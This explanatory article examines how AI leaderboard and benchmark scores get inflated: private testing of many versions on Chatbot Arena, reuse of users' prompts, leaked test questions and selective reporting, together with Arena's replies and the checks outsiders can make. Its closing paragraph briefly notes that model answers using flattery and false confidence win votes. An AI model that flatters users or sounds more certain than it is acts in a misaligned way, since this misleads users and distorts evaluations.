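The part of the chosen version's score that came from luck shrinks as new votes come in, but the rest doesn't. The rest reflects a better model, and helps users, if that version reasons better than the others, but if the 27 versions differ mainly in tone, the company has only found the tone that voters like best.

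Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself by entering one of Cohere's models twice under different codenames. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

### Prompts that come round again

Private tests also give companies data, because a company that runs its own model for the site can record every prompt that users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one private version to 19.4% with three.

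Companies can use old Arena prompts to prepare for new ones because some prompts recur. Of the Arena prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small model, varying the share of Arena conversations in the training data but keeping the total amount of training the same. An AI judge then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

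| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate rose a lot while its MMLU score stayed flat. The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned to suit Arena without getting better in general. But MMLU doesn't measure how well a model writes or follows instructions, so the flat score can't show that the improvement was superficial. Human ratings on prompts from outside Arena would have been a better check.

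### Arena's reply

Arena welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed most of the main findings. The researchers have since revised the paper, and the two sides are now closer on several points than their language suggests.

Arena denied that it had an unstated policy favouring big labs. It had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for. Since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. The revised paper still calls the policy unstated. Arena promised to state explicitly that companies may test several versions, which suggests the old rules hadn't made this clear.

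Arena had a stronger case against the claim that testing ten versions could add about 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that this number came from a simulation whose result depended entirely on how different the researchers assumed the versions were. For ten versions to produce a 100-point gain, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is a lot for versions of one model. When Arena simulated identical versions, it found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

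Singh and colleagues responded by adding a calculation based on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives a gain of 17.7 points from 50 identical versions, though their formula gives an upper limit and the exact figure is about 14. They consider differing versions more realistic and now report a gain of 50 points from 20 of those, but the 100-point figure still appears elsewhere in the paper. Arena replies that real differences between versions aren't a problem, because a benchmark is supposed to help people find the best model. That is a fair answer if the score is meant to measure voters' preferences, but it is less convincing if people read the score as a measure of general ability.

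Arena pointed out that the two copies of the same model had overlapping margins of error (about 27 points for one and 20 for the other). This is correct, so the experiment found nothing wrong with the scoring. But the overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from ordinary noise.

Arena also objected that the paper put open models' share of the data at 8.8%, while Arena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The lower figure left out models such as Llama, whose weights are free to download but whose licences restrict their use. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other open models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

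The paper describes the rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% as a gain of 112%. Arena objected that the win rates came from an AI judge scoring answers to a fixed set of prompts, ArenaHard, and not from Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. Arena is still right that the experiment doesn't measure the effect on its own scores, because a correlation across existing models doesn't show that a model trained specifically on Arena prompts would gain as much with human voters.

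The last dispute was over how often models appear in battles. Singh and colleagues reported that the most frequently shown Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with about 3% for the most frequently shown models from Reka and the Allen Institute for AI. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the 34% figures are probably too high. Each is the highest daily rate in samples of 100 to 200 battles, and picking the highest of many noisy rates inflates the result, just as picking the best of many private versions inflates a model's score.

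Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address selective publication. Arena had said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, but the company can still use the scores to decide which model to release.

### What Arena has changed since

In 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* introduced a "provisional" label for a model's score if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label stayed until the released model received 2,000 new votes. By April 30, 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* had extended a similar label to every model tested anonymously before release, but required only "enough" new votes instead of a fixed number. Arena now also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles, as the researchers had asked.

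A lucky gain shrinks only gradually if Arena combines new votes with the old ones. A 13-point gain from 3,000 votes would still be about 8 points after another 2,000, and would take about 35,000 new votes to fall below 1 point. If Arena used only votes cast after the release, the gain would disappear at once.

Arena has also lowered the minimum number of votes a model needs to be listed, which could make luck more important. The 2025 policy required 3,000 votes for a public model, unless the model's score was already clearly different from those of the models ranked near it. The minimum is now 1,000, though Arena usually collects more. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the luckiest of 27 identical versions would gain about 22 points on average.

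Arena still lets companies test several versions of a model and sends them the results privately. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every tested version's score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Willison asked for a note beside each leading model with the number of versions its maker had tried and their scores. Private testing was already common in 2025, when LMArena counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public ones.

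Arena still adjusts how often models appear. In its April policy, it mentioned showing new and leading models more often, but in the latest version it mentions only adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. Arena weights the votes so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores, but weighting can't equalize the number of prompts each company receives.

People can also try to manipulate an open vote directly. Studies cited by Singh and colleagues found that this could be cheap, although Arena has safeguards against it.

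### How quiz scores rise

A model can score well on a public quiz because its training data included the questions. If a model has memorised a share c of the answers and would otherwise get a share p of the questions right, its score rises by

c(1 − p)

If a model has memorised 15% of the answers, a score that would have been 70% rises to 74.5%, and one that would have been 30% rises to 40.5%. Leaked answers therefore help weak models most and can shrink the gap between weak and strong ones. This may happen without the developer intending it, because people copy test questions onto websites that later become training data.

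Fresh questions are the most direct way to detect a leak. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on newly held mathematics contests. The researchers found strong signs that models had already seen problems from the 2024 AIME, an American contest whose problems had been online for about a year. Models still did well on some difficult new contests, so memorisation didn't explain all of their apparent ability.

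Scores on programming tests can also be inflated if models have already seen the problems. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave models only the description of a software bug and asked which file needed fixing. The best models named the right file up to 76% of the time for projects in SWE-bench, but at most 53% of the time for projects outside it. Some of that gap could come from knowing famous projects well rather than from having seen the test problems. OpenAI found more direct evidence on SWE-bench Verified, where every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for some tasks. It stopped reporting scores on that test in February 2026.

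Training on similar questions is harder to classify. Training a model on thousands of school mathematics problems may teach it mathematics, or only how to answer one test's questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new problems to match those in the GSM8K benchmark. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on these, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting.

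### Choosing which quiz results to publish

Developers can also inflate quiz results by publishing only the best ones. Suppose a model consistently gets 168 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions either right or wrong, but has an even chance on each of the other 30. Its score then varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the best of ten runs will be about 2 points above its average, which is as large as many of the leads over rival models that developers announce.

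A company can also inflate its scores by choosing which version of a model to test on each benchmark. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results had been "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could then have been genuine even if no single model achieved all of them. Training on the test questions is a different practice, and Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, had firmly denied that Meta did it.

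Scores also depend on the choice of marking rules. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, first rejected multiple-choice replies worded as "The best answer is A", then decided to accept them. According to The Decoder, the change raised Llama 4 Scout's score on the evaluator's index from 36 to 43, but Maverick's only from 49 to 50. The correction was reasonable, but a developer could gain just as much by trying several marking rules and reporting the most favourable score.

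### What outsiders can check

Rerunning a quiz on the released model corrects for lucky runs, unusual marking rules and special versions that nobody else can use. It can't reveal whether the answers leaked, because a model that has memorised them will get the same high score.

To find a leak, outsiders need new questions of similar difficulty, and small leaks take many questions to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 4.5-point rise in the earlier example, they need about 1,550 old questions and as many new ones. With 198 of each, the size of GPQA Diamond, the rise would have to be about 13 points for them to have the same chance. Testing several models helps to distinguish leaks from differences in difficulty. If most models score 3 points lower on the new questions and one scores 12 points lower, that model was probably trained on some of the old ones.

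Rewriting old questions takes less work than writing new ones. If a model has memorised only the final answer to a problem, it can't rely on that answer once the numbers or the order of the options change. But it may still apply a memorised method, and the rewritten question may be harder than the original.

Keeping questions private prevents most accidental leaks, but the company being tested may still see them. If the model runs on the company's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, just as Arena's users send their prompts. The evaluator must then rely on the company's agreement not to keep or use the questions. A company that receives a score for every new version can also choose the one that scored highest by luck, even if it never looks at the questions.

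Votes are harder to check. Anyone can add a term for answer length to the Bradley–Terry formula and apply it to the votes that Arena publishes, but outsiders can't reliably count the private versions a company has tested. Even Singh and colleagues had to ask anonymous models to identify themselves. If Arena disclosed the number of versions and how many votes each received, readers could estimate the largest gain that luck was likely to produce, but they still couldn't tell how much the company had learned from users' prompts.

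Score inflation from flattery and false confidence is the hardest to correct, because the people who vote for such answers really do prefer them. Detecting it takes a separate measure, such as checking the facts or whether users completed their work. Planned studies need the same checks. Their organisers can prevent selective publication by choosing released models and publishing every result, but paid raters can still favour flattering answers.
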